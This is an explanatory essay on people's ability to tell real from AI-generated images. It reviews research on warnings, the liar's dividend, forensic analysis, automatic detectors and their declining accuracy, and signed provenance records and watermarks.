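With news stories, people may already be too suspicious. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025) pooled 67 articles with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. Participants told true news from false quite well, but they were better at rejecting false stories than at accepting true ones. They were also more sceptical of news that went against their politics, so extra suspicion may fall mostly on what a person already dislikes. These findings may not carry over to pictures, because judging the stories mostly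 depended on knowledge and plausibility, and people judging pictures have leaned towards "real" in some experiments and towards "fake" in others.

### Warnings and tips

Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022), in *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, tested the effect of a warning on its own. They filmed an actor playing a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine, and made a deepfake version of the same speech. In 2020 they showed 1,396 Americans one version or the other. Half of those shown each version first read a warning that computers could now make people appear to say things they had never said.

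Without the warning, people could not tell the fake video from the genuine one, and the warning did not help. On a seven-point scale, it raised their belief that they were watching a deepfake by 0.5 points for the fake video and 0.73 points for the genuine one. The difference could be chance, but a useful warning would have raised suspicion more for the fake.

A second experiment used only a genuine 2002 clip of the Republican politician Mitt Romney promising to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. Among 1,925 people who knew Romney was a Republican, the warning raised the share who thought the clip was a deepfake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also lowered the share who later agreed that he had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points, even though the warned group had watched him say so.

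The warning appeared directly above the video, which makes its effect stronger than that of a news report read the week before. It was also alarming and taught people nothing about what to look for. Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu compared general advice with more practical advice in *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (2025). They asked 1,012 Americans to rate 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false headlines with AI-generated images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true). One group first read general tips adapted from Facebook's, such as being sceptical of information and noticing how it makes you feel. Another read tips on AI images, covering odd details, garbled text and a sharp foreground against a blurry background. A third group read nothing.

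| Group | Belief in false headlines with AI images | Belief in real headlines | Median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| Tips on AI images | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in both kinds of headline by about half a point and did not significantly improve people's ability to tell them apart. The tips on AI images did improve that ability, but they lowered belief in real headlines as much as the general tips had. Some of the specific advice probably caused false alarms, because many portrait photographers also aim for a sharp subject against a blurry background. Tips on judging cancer news had a similar effect in *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, making US adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate stories.

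A warning can also weaken evidence without convincing people that it is fake. In the three experiments of *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, people watched a deepfake of someone appearing to admit guilt. Those given a general warning that deepfakes exist were no more likely to say that this video was one, but they judged the person less guilty. That doubt was justified because the video was fake, but the same doubt about a genuine confession would benefit a guilty person.

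Some teaching avoids these losses. In *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, Simchon, Zipori and colleagues reanalysed 33 experiments on "inoculation" with 37,025 people. This method shows people manipulators' techniques so that they can recognise them later. Inoculation games and videos made people better at telling reliable news from unreliable news without making them more inclined to call everything unreliable. The experiments dealt with news, where the techniques include emotional language, so the results may not carry over to a well-made fake photograph, which may contain nothing comparable to recognise.

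For pictures, the best counterexample is the talk that Kamali and colleagues gave to intelligence analysts, which mainly reduced their mistakes on real photographs. The speaker cautioned them against relying too much on any single clue, which may be why they did not start calling more real photographs fake. But only 32 analysts took part, so the true improvement on real photographs could be anywhere from 1 to 28 points. A larger test by Geissler and colleagues reported a 13-point gain on fakes with no loss of trust in real images, but its results were too imprecise to show, as they had intended, that any change in accuracy on real images was smaller than five points. Two weeks later, the people who had received the lesson no longer did significantly better on fakes than those who had not.

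### The liar's dividend

If warnings make people doubt genuine recordings, they may also increase the liar's dividend, which the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named in *Deep Fakes* (2019). A liar can dismiss a genuine recording as fake without making a deepfake, or even knowing how, as long as the audience has heard of deepfakes.

Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether it helps politicians to claim that real scandals are fake. They ran five survey experiments with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Each participant learned of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two Democrats and two Republicans, had said something insensitive or embarrassing. None of the four was still in office or running for it. In four of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or a false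 claim, written by the researchers, that the story was fake. One version of the claim stressed how hard it had become to know what was true, and the other blamed the politician's opponents.

Two of the experiments also showed some participants the scandal on video, while others read a transcript of the same clip.

Against written reports, the false claims raised support for the politician by about 0.17 standard deviations when they stressed uncertainty and 0.21 when they blamed opponents. In the first experiment, the share of readers who said they would not support the politician fell from 44% to between 32% and 34%. Even people from the opposing party became less opposed. Against video, the claims raised support in only one of four tests, in which a politician blamed opponents just after the 2022 elections. The video results mostly go against Rini's fear that public figures would escape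 being held to account for what recordings show.

The results for text and video may differ simply because the politician in the video had to make a bigger claim, that somebody had made a deepfake, whereas the politician in the written version only had to deny a story. It is also unclear how much of the dividend is due to modern worries about fakes. In another of the experiments, claiming misinformation earned more support than apologising, but not significantly more than a plain denial, which politicians have always been able to make.

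The reassuring result on video may not have lasted. The last of these experiments took place in November 2022, before tools for generating realistic media were widely available. Between the two video experiments, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes had already fallen from 22% to 8%. People in the DF26 test could hardly tell some recent generated clips from genuine ones, so a politician's claim that a video is fake is now more plausible. Schiff and colleagues did not test still photographs, which are easier to fake than video. People have also known for much longer that photographs can be faked.

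### Genuine recordings that people called fake

In 2021 police in Pennsylvania accused a woman of trying to get high school cheerleaders thrown off their squad by making a deepfake of them vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and prosecutors later admitted that they could not prove it was fake. Ternovski and colleagues recount that the arresting officer said he had relied on his "naked eye". He had no obvious reason to want the video to be fake, but he had presumably heard that such videos could be, and he mistook a real one for a fake.

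In January 2021 Donald Trump posted a video in which he conceded the 2020 election. Some of his supporters suggested that it was a deepfake, even though he had posted it himself, because they did not want it to be true. Believers in spirit photography had resisted Buguet's confession in much the same way, though they were defending a fake rather than rejecting a genuine recording.

Officials use the same tactic on photographs. In 2017 Alfonso Dastis, then Spain's foreign minister, responded to pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying he had seen "fake photos that date back to 2012". That may well have been true of some pictures, and it invited people to doubt all of them without making a claim about any particular one. Schiff and colleagues also mention Gabon, where an allegation that a video of the president looking healthy was a deepfake helped spur an attempted coup.

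These cases are too few to show how often people reject genuine recordings. Most people who wrongly decide that a picture is AI-made scroll on, and nobody corrects them or records the mistake. Software can now also give a suspicious viewer a wrong answer. Full Fact (2026) found that a Google tool labelled five images shared by politicians as made or edited with AI, though the people who posted them said they were not.

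### Worry, confidence and the cost of doubting

In a 2024 survey of eight countries that *Don't Panic Yet* cites, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to create fake content. Most of the US adults in the 2025 Verasight poll had at least some confidence in their ability to spot AI-made material. The two surveys asked different people, but someone who holds both attitudes is likely to mistake real images for fakes. A person who expects fakes and trusts their own eye has little reason to look for the original before rejecting a picture.

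Cuihua (Cindy) Shen, a professor of communication at UC Davis, distrusts such self-assessments because people are notoriously bad at rating their own skills, so she and her colleagues included objective tests in their scale of media literacy. Shen also objects to general suspicion. Believing what one saw used to be useful, she argues, because it saved people the effort of questioning every picture. Making scepticism the default is "so inefficient because it puts the burden on individuals" when the problem lies in the system that supplies the pictures. She compares online media to a reservoir that a few polluters can spoil for everyone. The platforms could reduce the spread of poor material, but they may profit from the attention it attracts.

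In the headline experiment, people who had read the tips on AI images took a median of 12.3 seconds per headline, against 10.3 for people who had read nothing. At two extra seconds per post, someone who looked at 300 posts a day would spend roughly ten more minutes on them. That isn't much if the tips work, but they improved discernment only slightly and also reduced belief in real news.

Shen, who teaches media literacy, doesn't think it useless, but she argues that it can't fix this kind of problem alone. Moving the burden to governments also has risks. Singapore's 2019 law against online falsehoods penalises people and platforms for false or misleading content, and critics say ministers can use it to silence them.

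### When wariness is reasonable

The 5% in the first example is only an assumption. Fakes are more common among striking pictures from unknown accounts than in a news agency's feed, and treating the two alike would be a mistake. In the right-hand columns of the table, suspicion is usually correct.

Whether to act on a suspicion also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. After the 54% viewer flags an image in the 5% example, the odds are still about 16 to 1 that it is genuine, so acting on the flag makes sense only if believing a fake would do more than 16 times as much harm as rejecting a genuine image. The harm from believing a fake can easily be that much greater. Someone who gets a call from a relative urgently asking for money may lose their savings by believing a fake, but loses only a few minutes by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number.

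For Network Rail, wrongly dismissing a picture was the more dangerous mistake. If its staff had dismissed the picture of the Carlisle Bridge as probably AI, they would have been right, but on another day the same habit could send a train over a damaged bridge. Inspecting the bridge delayed trains, but that was better than guessing. On a smaller scale, most viewers can also avoid guessing by withholding judgment about a picture and not sharing it until they know more. Quizzes that accept only "real" or "fake" as an answer can't measure how often people do this.

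The experiments support this kind of selective wariness only indirectly, because they removed the information it would depend on. To isolate the effect of one message, Schiff and colleagues cropped the news banners out of their videos; Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu used headlines without sources; and Ternovski and colleagues left out most of the context in which people normally hear about deepfakes. The results therefore apply best to a picture separated from its source, such as a screenshot forwarded in a group chat. They can't show whether a warned reader would keep trusting a news agency's photograph while doubting a stranger's, or would start to doubt both.

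## Forensic analysis and automatic detectors

Analysts can measure the pixels of a screenshot even when it has been forwarded without its source. By the late 2000s, doctored pictures were appearing in tabloids, scientific journals and courtrooms. Farid wrote in *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* that a field of digital forensics had emerged in about five years to deal with them. Analysts in this field look for evidence in the geometry of the scene, the history of the file, the camera's sensor, or patterns that software has learned from examples.

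### Shadows and perspective

A straight line from a point on a shadow through the point on the object that cast it leads to the light. Apart from some lens distortion, a camera turns straight lines in the scene into straight lines in the picture. If one lamp or the sun lit everything, the lines for all the objects must meet at one point, often outside the frame. *Perspective (In)consistency of Paint by Text* (2022) notes that this holds for near and distant lights, and for shadows falling on any surface.

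Suppose an analyst measures positions on a print of a car parked between two posts, in centimetres across and up from a mark near the bottom left. The top of the left post is at (2, 2) and the tip of its shadow is at (1, 0). The line through them passes through (6, 10). The top of the right post is at (10, 2) and the tip of its shadow is at (11, 0). The line through these passes through (6, 10) too, so the sun should be at that point. A corner of the car's roof is at (8, 2) and its shadow is at (8, 0), which gives a vertical line that misses the sun by 2 cm. The same sun would have cast the corner's shadow half a centimetre further right, so somebody probably added the car.

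Farid and the psychologist Mary Bravo reported in 2010 that people are remarkably bad at noticing even simple errors in shadows, reflections and perspective. The photographers who objected to William Mumler's spirit photographs could see that the light came from opposite sides, but an error of half a centimetre is easy to overlook and takes a ruler to find.

Farid (2015), in *Photo Forensics*, cautions that the result depends on how accurately the analyst picks the points. In this example, marking the roof corner a millimetre off would shift the line by 5 mm at the sun's height, much less than the 2 cm error, but a blurred shadow could cause a bigger mistake. In *Exposing photo manipulation with inconsistent shadows*, Kee, O'Brien and Farid (2013) dealt with uncertain points by treating each shadow as a limit on where the light could be. Software then searches for a position within all the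 limits. If there is none, that is evidence of tampering, but finding one shows only that the shadows are plausible.

Perspective can also reveal edits. Lines that are parallel in a scene, such as the edges of a straight road or a row of windows, should converge on one point in the picture. A sign whose edges converge somewhere else may have been pasted in.

These tests don't require the original picture, the camera or a high-quality file. They can prove that one light could not have produced the shadows in a picture, but they can't prove that a picture is genuine, because a careful forger can get the shadows right. *Digital Image Forensics vs. Image Composition* (2016) describes software that adds shadows and relights pasted objects, but notes that shadows that convince a viewer may still fail a geometric test.

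### Repeated JPEG compression

Most photographs online are JPEG files. To save one, software divides the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and describes each block as a mixture of 64 patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. It divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. A bigger step makes a smaller file and loses more detail.

Rounding leaves a trace if someone opens the file, edits it and saves it with a different step. If the first step was 5, the strengths in the saved file are 0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on. Saving again with a step of 3 divides these by 3 and rounds them to 0, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 10. The values 1, 4, 6 and 9 are almost entirely missing, and similar gaps appear among the higher values. A picture saved only once has no such gaps. The two pictures look the same to a viewer, but software can find the gaps by counting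 the values across thousands of blocks.

This shows only that someone saved the file twice, which also happens when a person crops a photo. The evidence of forgery is a difference between parts of the picture. If an editor pastes in an object from another file, the background has the gaps but the object usually doesn't, because its blocks were positioned differently or used a different step. The University of Vigo's *Are you able to spot any forgery in the image below?* presents a program, FAWRENSIAN, that maps these differences. It also estimates the quality setting of the first save and lists camera models that fit it.

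The method works without the original or the camera, but it needs a file close to the one the editor saved. Resizing destroys the old grid of blocks, and heavy compression can hide the gaps, so an analyst will ask for the file before settling for a screenshot.

### The noise pattern of a camera's sensor

Some light-sensitive cells in a digital camera respond slightly more strongly than others, usually by about 1% or less. If S is the light reaching a cell and K is that cell's small deviation, the camera records roughly S(1 + K) plus random noise. The noise changes with every picture, but K stays the same.

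To find K, an analyst takes perhaps 50 pictures from the camera, uses a filter to remove the visible scene from each, and averages what remains. Averaging 50 pictures shrinks the random noise about sevenfold and leaves K, which acts as the camera's fingerprint. The analyst then filters the disputed picture the same way and compares the remainder with the fingerprint, region by region. A strong match ties the picture to that particular camera, not just its model. If one region doesn't match, somebody may have replaced it, though very dark and overexposed areas can also fail to match because they carry little of the pattern.

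The method needs the camera, or a set of pictures known to come from it, and a file that nobody has heavily compressed or resized. Unusually, it gives positive evidence that a picture came from a camera, so it can help a photographer who has been falsely accused of using AI. It doesn't show whether the scene was staged, and the Cottingley cousins' photographs of paper fairies would have passed if they had been taken with a digital camera. A missing match is weak evidence of fakery, because modern phones merge several exposures and correct for movement, which can scramble the pattern.

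### Classifiers trained on examples

To build automatic detectors, Poletti, Ilyes and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Images*, took neural networks that could already recognise everyday objects and trained them further on 162,000 real photographs and 209,000 generated images. Each detector gives a new picture a score, and a threshold turns the score into "real" or "fake". On the researchers' own test sets, four detectors averaged between 94 and 96 out of 100 on F1, a measure that combines the share of fakes caught with the share of flags that are correct.

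Classifiers are appealing largely because anyone who can upload a file can use one. A classifier can show that a picture resembles the fakes in its training data more than the real photographs, but this is weaker evidence than an impossible shadow because it includes no physical claim that another person can check. Poletti and colleagues asked 100 people to mark and explain the signs of AI in generated pictures. For any single reason people gave, such as odd lighting or anatomy, the areas they marked overlapped little with the areas that had most influenced the detectors.

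The detector may also have learned something irrelevant. *Reality Perception Gap* (Liu, Luan and colleagues, 2026) notes that high scores on earlier video tests came partly from accidental differences between the real and generated clips, such as their frame rates.

### Test scores and circulating media

Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, the area under a curve that plots hit rate against false alarm rate. AUC equals the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

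Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, tested nine open-source detectors on videos, recordings and images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. They report that AUC, which is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for guessing, was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on the test sets in the detectors' original publications. The individual video scores imply a fall of about 41%, but most of the detectors were close to guessing whichever figure is right.

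Commercial products did better. The best reached 78% accuracy on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. The audio figure may be too high, because the team had used commercial detectors to help label some of the recordings. The collection was probably harder to judge than an ordinary feed, because people had submitted many of the items when they couldn't decide whether they were real.

Newer tests show similar falls. For *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) generated 16,056 clips from the first frames of genuine videos of wars, disasters and other emergencies. For *WildAIGC-Bench*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 600 generated or AI-edited images that had circulated online, each with evidence of how it was made, and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

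| Test | Detectors | Score on earlier test sets | Score on the new material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chandra and colleagues, video | 3 | AUC 0.87–0.96 | AUC 0.50–0.63 |
| Chandra and colleagues, audio | 3 | AUC 0.99–1.00 | AUC 0.43–0.58 |
| Chandra and colleagues, images | 3 | AUC 0.94–0.99 | AUC 0.52–0.56 |
| Liang and colleagues, crisis videos | 7 | AUC 0.68–0.99 | AUC 0.44–0.57 |
| Yu and colleagues, circulating images | 10 | Balanced accuracy 59–95% | Balanced accuracy 50–67% |

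General-purpose AI models did better than the ten specialised detectors in Yu and colleagues' test. The general-purpose models' balanced accuracy averaged 73%, and the best of them, Gemini-3.8-Flash, caught 60% of the fakes while flagging 1.6% of the genuine photographs. If 5% of images were fake, about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Some of this skill comes from knowledge of events rather than the pixels. Another model, Kimi-K3, rejected a picture of the Hollywood sign on fire partly because the sign had survived the wildfire. The models' training data may also have included some of the pictures, or articles debunking them.

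Anyone who acts on individual flags needs a detector with a low false alarm rate, so Liu and colleagues measured how many fakes each of 18 video detectors caught while flagging only 1% of real videos. The best caught 14%. In a feed where 5% of videos were fake, that detector would miss about six out of seven fakes, and fewer than half of the videos it flagged would be fake.

### Why the scores fall

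New generators leave different traces from the ones a detector has learned. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested detectors on about 21,700 images from X, identifying the AI-made ones partly through Community Notes, which users write to add context to misleading posts. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI-made images from early 2023 but 39% of those from late 2025. False alarms stayed roughly constant, so the detectors were worse at telling newer fakes from real images.

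The same thing happens with voices. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) describes earlier research in which detectors that were 99% accurate on a standard laboratory collection did worse than guessing on outside recordings. Results on newer voices are better. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a detector was 94.5% accurate, more than 20 percentage points better than listeners, though its accuracy fell to about 84% on two newer families of speech generator.

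Compression can destroy the traces even when the generator is familiar. Liu and colleagues put the same videos through up to 30 rounds of the kind of processing social platforms apply to uploads. The detector WaveRep had an AUC of 0.93 before processing and was close to guessing after five rounds. Another detector, D3, stayed near 0.69 throughout, so it was robust but never very good. When Liang and colleagues simulated sharing in a different way, the average hit rate of five versions of AI models trained to detect fakes fell from 46% to 1.4%.

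Resizing images also weakens detectors. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, tested a detector from their own company, BitMind, and found that its AUC on one set of images fell from 0.94 to 0.80 after the images were shrunk.

Detectors can also flag genuine footage as generated. Autofocus hunting, skewed motion and grain in low light are common in phone videos, and in Liu and colleagues' test they raised D3's false alarm rate by 39 percentage points. Someone who films an emergency in the dark with a shaking phone is therefore more likely to be falsely accused.

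Small edits are a separate problem, because most of the picture is real. Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on 20 edited images and their originals. For 17 of these pairs, most of the systems classified both versions as real. In one case, somebody had used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph of a shopfront, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the systems classified both versions of that photograph correctly.

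### Laboratories, newsrooms, platforms and banks

Specialist laboratories can combine several methods, ask for a better file and, if a case reaches trial, explain their findings under cross-examination. This takes time, and experts can still disagree, as they did over Paul Hansen's photograph of the Gaza funeral.

Journalists need to know within hours whether media is fake. TrueMedia.org, a non-profit service, let journalists and fact-checkers submit suspicious media from April 2024, and opened to the public that September. Much of Chandra and colleagues' collection came from these submissions. To decide which items were fake, the team looked for the original source with reverse image searches and searches for quoted words, read professional fact-checks, and examined the media for errors such as lips out of step with speech. It never relied on detectors alone, though it had access to many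 commercial ones.

Platforms use detectors on a scale that no team of analysts could match, but their purpose may not be to stop deception. *Detecting AI-Generated Content on Social Media with Multi-modal Language Models* (2026) describes a system that checks every post with more than 500 views, or millions of posts a day. The platform used it to find accounts that post a lot of AI content and showed those accounts less often to new and occasional users, but exempted accounts with high engagement. The reported benefits were a 0.21% rise in views among occasional users and a similar rise in visits by young adults. These figures don't measure how many people the system protected from fakes or how many accounts it demoted by mistake.

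Banks and other companies that verify customers remotely have an easier task in one respect, because they can decide how a customer takes the picture and ask for another if the first looks doubtful. Incode's detector, designed mainly for identity checks, rejects pictures in which it can't find a large enough face. A tool like this may work well at a bank's login screen but be unreliable on a picture of a protest.

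### What a percentage means

Many public tools return a figure such as "87% AI". This is usually the classifier's score, which users may mistake for the chance that the picture is fake or the share of it that AI made. The score matches a real probability only if the developers have adjusted it using similar material and fakes are about as common among the pictures being checked as they were in that material. Miyachi and Uys report that their own detector's probabilities become much less reliable after heavy editing or recompression.

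*Fit for Purpose?* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested nine commercial image detectors on political pictures from social media. Their accuracy ranged from 49% to 94%. Several companies advertised more than 98%, but four of the tools scored below 65%. About 86% of the pictures were fake, so labeling every picture fake would have been more accurate than five of the nine tools. The same strategy would have been more accurate than all three video tools tested.

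One of those video tools was the best of the three at ranking fakes above real videos, yet it missed two thirds of the fakes because its threshold was badly set. Lin and colleagues argue that ordinary users cannot fix this. Choosing a better threshold requires a set of similar videos already known to be real or fake, and people consult a detector because they don't know which videos are real.

People still use such answers to settle arguments. Chrysidis and colleagues found that writers of Community Notes often link to replies from Grok, the chatbot built into X, or to conversations with ChatGPT, as evidence that an image is AI-made. In their test, a Grok model caught 52% of the AI images and wrongly flagged 21% of the authentic ones. If 5% of images were AI-made, only about one in nine of its flags would be correct. The notes may be more accurate, since writers choose suspicious posts and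 other users rate the notes before they appear.

A detector's verdict can also depend on how someone saved the picture. Yu and colleagues tested 126 AI images both as they appeared in posts and cropped to show only the picture. Cropping raised one specialised detector's hit rate from 12% to 35%, but lowered GPT-5.6's from 62% to 34%. Part of the reason is that cropping removed captions and visible watermarks. Someone who wants a particular verdict can try several crops and tools until one produces it, then share only that result. A screenshot of "87% AI" can look authoritative to people who never saw the other results.

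### Whether detectors can keep up

Miyachi and Uys argue that detection can be a lasting defence, and that detectors go stale because developers train them once and don't update them. BitMind runs a continuous competition in which some participants supply new fakes and others submit detectors, and the company builds its product from the results. On images from generators that an older version had not trained on, that version had an AUC of 0.84 and the latest had 0.90. For video, the AUC rose from 0.86 to 0.94. BitMind was testing its own product, but Chandra and colleagues also got large gains when they retrained open-source detectors on some of their 2024 material. The AUC of one video detector rose from 0.63 to 0.82.

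Detectors can also be useful even when they get some items wrong. A newsroom can use their scores to decide which clips to check first, where a false alarm takes up only some of an editor's time. Roca and colleagues recommend detectors for images that arrive without a watermark or signed record, a category that includes much of what people see.

A forger can test versions of a fake against any public detector before posting, and needs only one that passes. BitMind runs a competition that rewards participants for making fakes that fool current detectors. Even with constant retraining, the company's own detector caught only 24% of the fake videos in *Deepfake-Eval-2024* at a false alarm rate of 1%. Liu and colleagues think retraining also has a limit, because a generator whose videos matched real ones in every measurable way would leave nothing to detect.

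Software is also a weak backup for viewers when both fail on the same items. Five reviewers all mistook the same 633 of Liang and colleagues' generated videos for real ones. On those videos, the seven older-style detectors had an average AUC of 0.475, slightly worse than guessing. So far, the evidence supports using detectors to sort large amounts of material, but not to accuse a person based on one score.

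Most benchmarks test a detector once, so they can't show which side is right about the long run. A better test would start the day a new generator comes out and measure how many of its fakes a detector catches at a 1% false alarm rate, after the fakes had been shared in ordinary ways. Researchers would repeat the test each week as developers retrain the detector, and do the same for each later generator. If the detection rate recovered within weeks to the same high level each time, detection would be a lasting defence with a short gap after each release. If it recovered to a lower level each time, detection would be getting less effective.

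Liu and colleagues' limit needs a separate test. Researchers could train a detector on as much output as they liked from one generator, then test it on new output from the same generator. If the detector did no better than guessing, even on uncompressed files, more training data would be unlikely to help. Researchers would then need to know how many of the fakes in circulation come from generators that good, because many forgers use whatever tool is free and easy to use.

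## Signed records, watermarks and labels

A record of a picture's origin, made when the camera took it or the software generated it, would still be useful against fakes that no detector or viewer could catch, because it doesn't depend on how real the picture looks. Newsrooms already check where pictures came from by demanding original files. Camera makers, software companies and AI developers have tried to put this information in the file itself, so that people without a picture desk can check it too.

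### The camera makers' early kits

In the 2000s Canon sold a kit for checking whether a picture had changed since the camera saved it. The camera generated verification data for each image file, and a smart card used with Canon's software checked it, according to IPA, the Japanese agency that certified the kit for the EOS-1D Mark III. Canon intended the kit for evidence photographs. Photography Bay (2010) quotes a statement that news agencies including the Associated Press used the system to enforce their rules on manipulation.

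The kit depended on a secret key inside the camera, and anyone who had the key could sign any picture as genuine. In November 2010 the security company ElcomSoft showed that it could extract keys from several Canon models and use them to sign altered pictures. Computerworld reported that Canon's software confirmed one of these pictures, of an astronaut planting the Soviet flag on the Moon, as unaltered.

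Nikon had a better design in theory. Its cameras signed pictures with a private key, and its software checked the signatures with a public key, so the software contained nothing that a forger could use. But the private key was still in the camera. Schneier on Security's *Nikon Image Authentication System Cracked* describes how ElcomSoft extracted that key too, about six months after its work on Canon. ElcomSoft concluded that passing Nikon's check did not prove that a picture was authentic. Even genuine pictures could not be verified this way, because the software could not tell them from forged ones.

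The kits had a second limitation, unrelated to security. They tested whether a file was unchanged, so a picture an editor had cropped would fail just as a forgery would.

### How Content Credentials work

Content Credentials, the signed records that follow the C2PA standard, are designed to work across manufacturers and to record edits instead of forbidding them. Six organisations, including Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC, started the project in 2021. C2PA (2025) reports more than 300 participating organisations and individuals.

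To make a record, a camera or program calculates a digest of the file, a short string of characters that depends on every part of the file it covers. Changing one pixel gives a completely different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same one. The camera or program then writes a list of statements, which includes the digest and what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited". The list may also give the time, place, camera model or AI system used.

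Next, the program signs the list with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The public key comes in a certificate, a file in which an independent authority confirms who owns the key. Web browsers use the same kind of certificate to check that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Finally, the program can ask a time-stamping service to confirm that the signed record existed at a certain moment.

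Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports the standard, crops it and sends it to a news site. At each stage, the software adds a new record and keeps the earlier ones inside it.

| Stage | What the software records | Whose certificate |
|---|---|---|
| The photographer takes the picture | "Created", with the time, the camera model and a digest of the file | Camera maker's |
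| The photographer crops it | The first record, "cropped", and a digest of the cropped file | Editing software company's |
| The picture desk resizes and publishes it | Both earlier records, "resized", "published" and a new digest | News organisation's |
| A reader posts a copy on a social platform | Nothing, because the platform makes a smaller copy without the records | Nobody's |

A reader on the news site can check the records with a program that calculates the digest of the picture on the screen and compares it with the signed one. The program also uses the public key to check that nobody has altered the signed statements, and then checks that the certificate leads back to an authority on C2PA's trusted list. If someone painted a shark into the street after publication, the digests would differ. If the forger then signed the new version with a home-made certificate, the signature would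 match, but the certificate would not lead back to an authority on the list.

The records are often lost at the last stage, because platforms usually copy an upload in several sizes and most do not carry the record over. Copying the old record unchanged would not be enough, since the smaller picture has a different digest. The platform would have to add its own record, as the news site did. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that screenshots and re-encoding also strip the records.

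C2PA's remedy for stripped records is to store a copy of the record in an online repository and hide an identifier in the picture. Someone who has the picture without its record can use the identifier to find the stored copy. If there is no identifier, software can search the repository for pictures that look nearly the same, and C2PA recommends that a person review those matches.

### Weaknesses in the standard

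Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, tested the standard and several checking programs and concluded that Content Credentials were not ready for journalism, financial disclosures or legal evidence. Neal Krawetz had earlier wrongly identified Paul Hansen's Gaza photograph as a composite, but this study is easier to trust because it includes files that other people can run through the same programs.

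One file came from a demonstration by Adam Horshack, who had got a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025. Months later, one approved checking program still reported the signature as valid and another reported it as invalid, and neither showed the revocation. The standard does not require programs to check for revoked certificates. The team changed the location in a picture from Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone without breaking the signature, because the phone excludes the location from the digest. The team also replaced the time stamp on a signed image, and the checking programs displayed the new date without a warning.

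The last example was a picture from an Arizona Secretary of State pilot project. Its signed record passed a check in January 2025 and failed a year later, though nobody had changed the file. C2PA explains that a record signed without a trusted time stamp stops being valid when the signing certificate expires, and that its owner can prevent this by adding a stamp before then. An archive would need to do this for every picture it wanted to keep verifiable.

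None of these examples changes the pixels of a signed photograph while keeping the original signature valid, so the claim that the standard fails all its security goals is harsher than the demonstrations alone suggest. But a news editor cares about dates and places as much as pixels, since people often mislead with a genuine picture from another year or country. The January 2026 version of the standard adopted some of the team's suggestions, and the April version did not address the rest.

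### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the picture or sound, so it can survive when a platform removes the attached record. People use the word loosely. *AI Watermarking* (2026) applies it to attached records and visible logos as well as hidden signals. Google DeepMind's SynthID is a hidden signal.

A simplified watermark shows why a hidden signal can survive editing. Suppose a picture has a million pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 255, and a secret pattern randomly assigns +1 or −1 to each pixel. The generator adds the pattern to the picture, changing it too little for anyone to see. To detect the pattern, software subtracts the picture's average brightness from each pixel's, multiplies the difference by the secret +1 or −1, and averages the results. If the pixels typically differ from the average by 50, the result for an unmarked picture will be about 0, give or take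 0.05, because the positive and negative values nearly cancel out. For a marked picture it will be about 1, which is 20 times the usual error, so the signal can still be detected if editing weakens it somewhat.

Cropping away three quarters of the picture doubles the usual error to 0.1. If compression then destroys half of the signal, the detector's answer is about 0.5, still five times the error. Fewer than one in a million unmarked pictures would score that high by chance. If the edits instead destroy 95% of the signal, the answer is 0.05, which the software can't distinguish from chance. The detector must also line up its pattern with what remains of the picture. Matching a picture to a camera's sensor uses similar arithmetic, but the manufacturer creates that pattern by accident.

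SynthID uses an encoder to add a signal to an image, video, audio or text, and a matching decoder to look for it. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google intends the signal to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. Heavy edits can still destroy it. The EBU (2026), the alliance of European public broadcasters, found that the detector missed a Google-made image in a photograph of a screen showing it. Some internet users offer tools that they claim remove the signal.

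Until recently, few people outside Google could check for SynthID watermarks. Google gave a detector to journalists and other early testers in 2025, then built checks into its Gemini chatbot, its browser and its search engine. On 7 October 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally* (Kohli, 2026) announced a separate website for checking files. The site is open to everyone and covers the tools of four companies, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026). Google bars bulk queries, which makes it harder for a forger to test thousands of edited versions until one passes.

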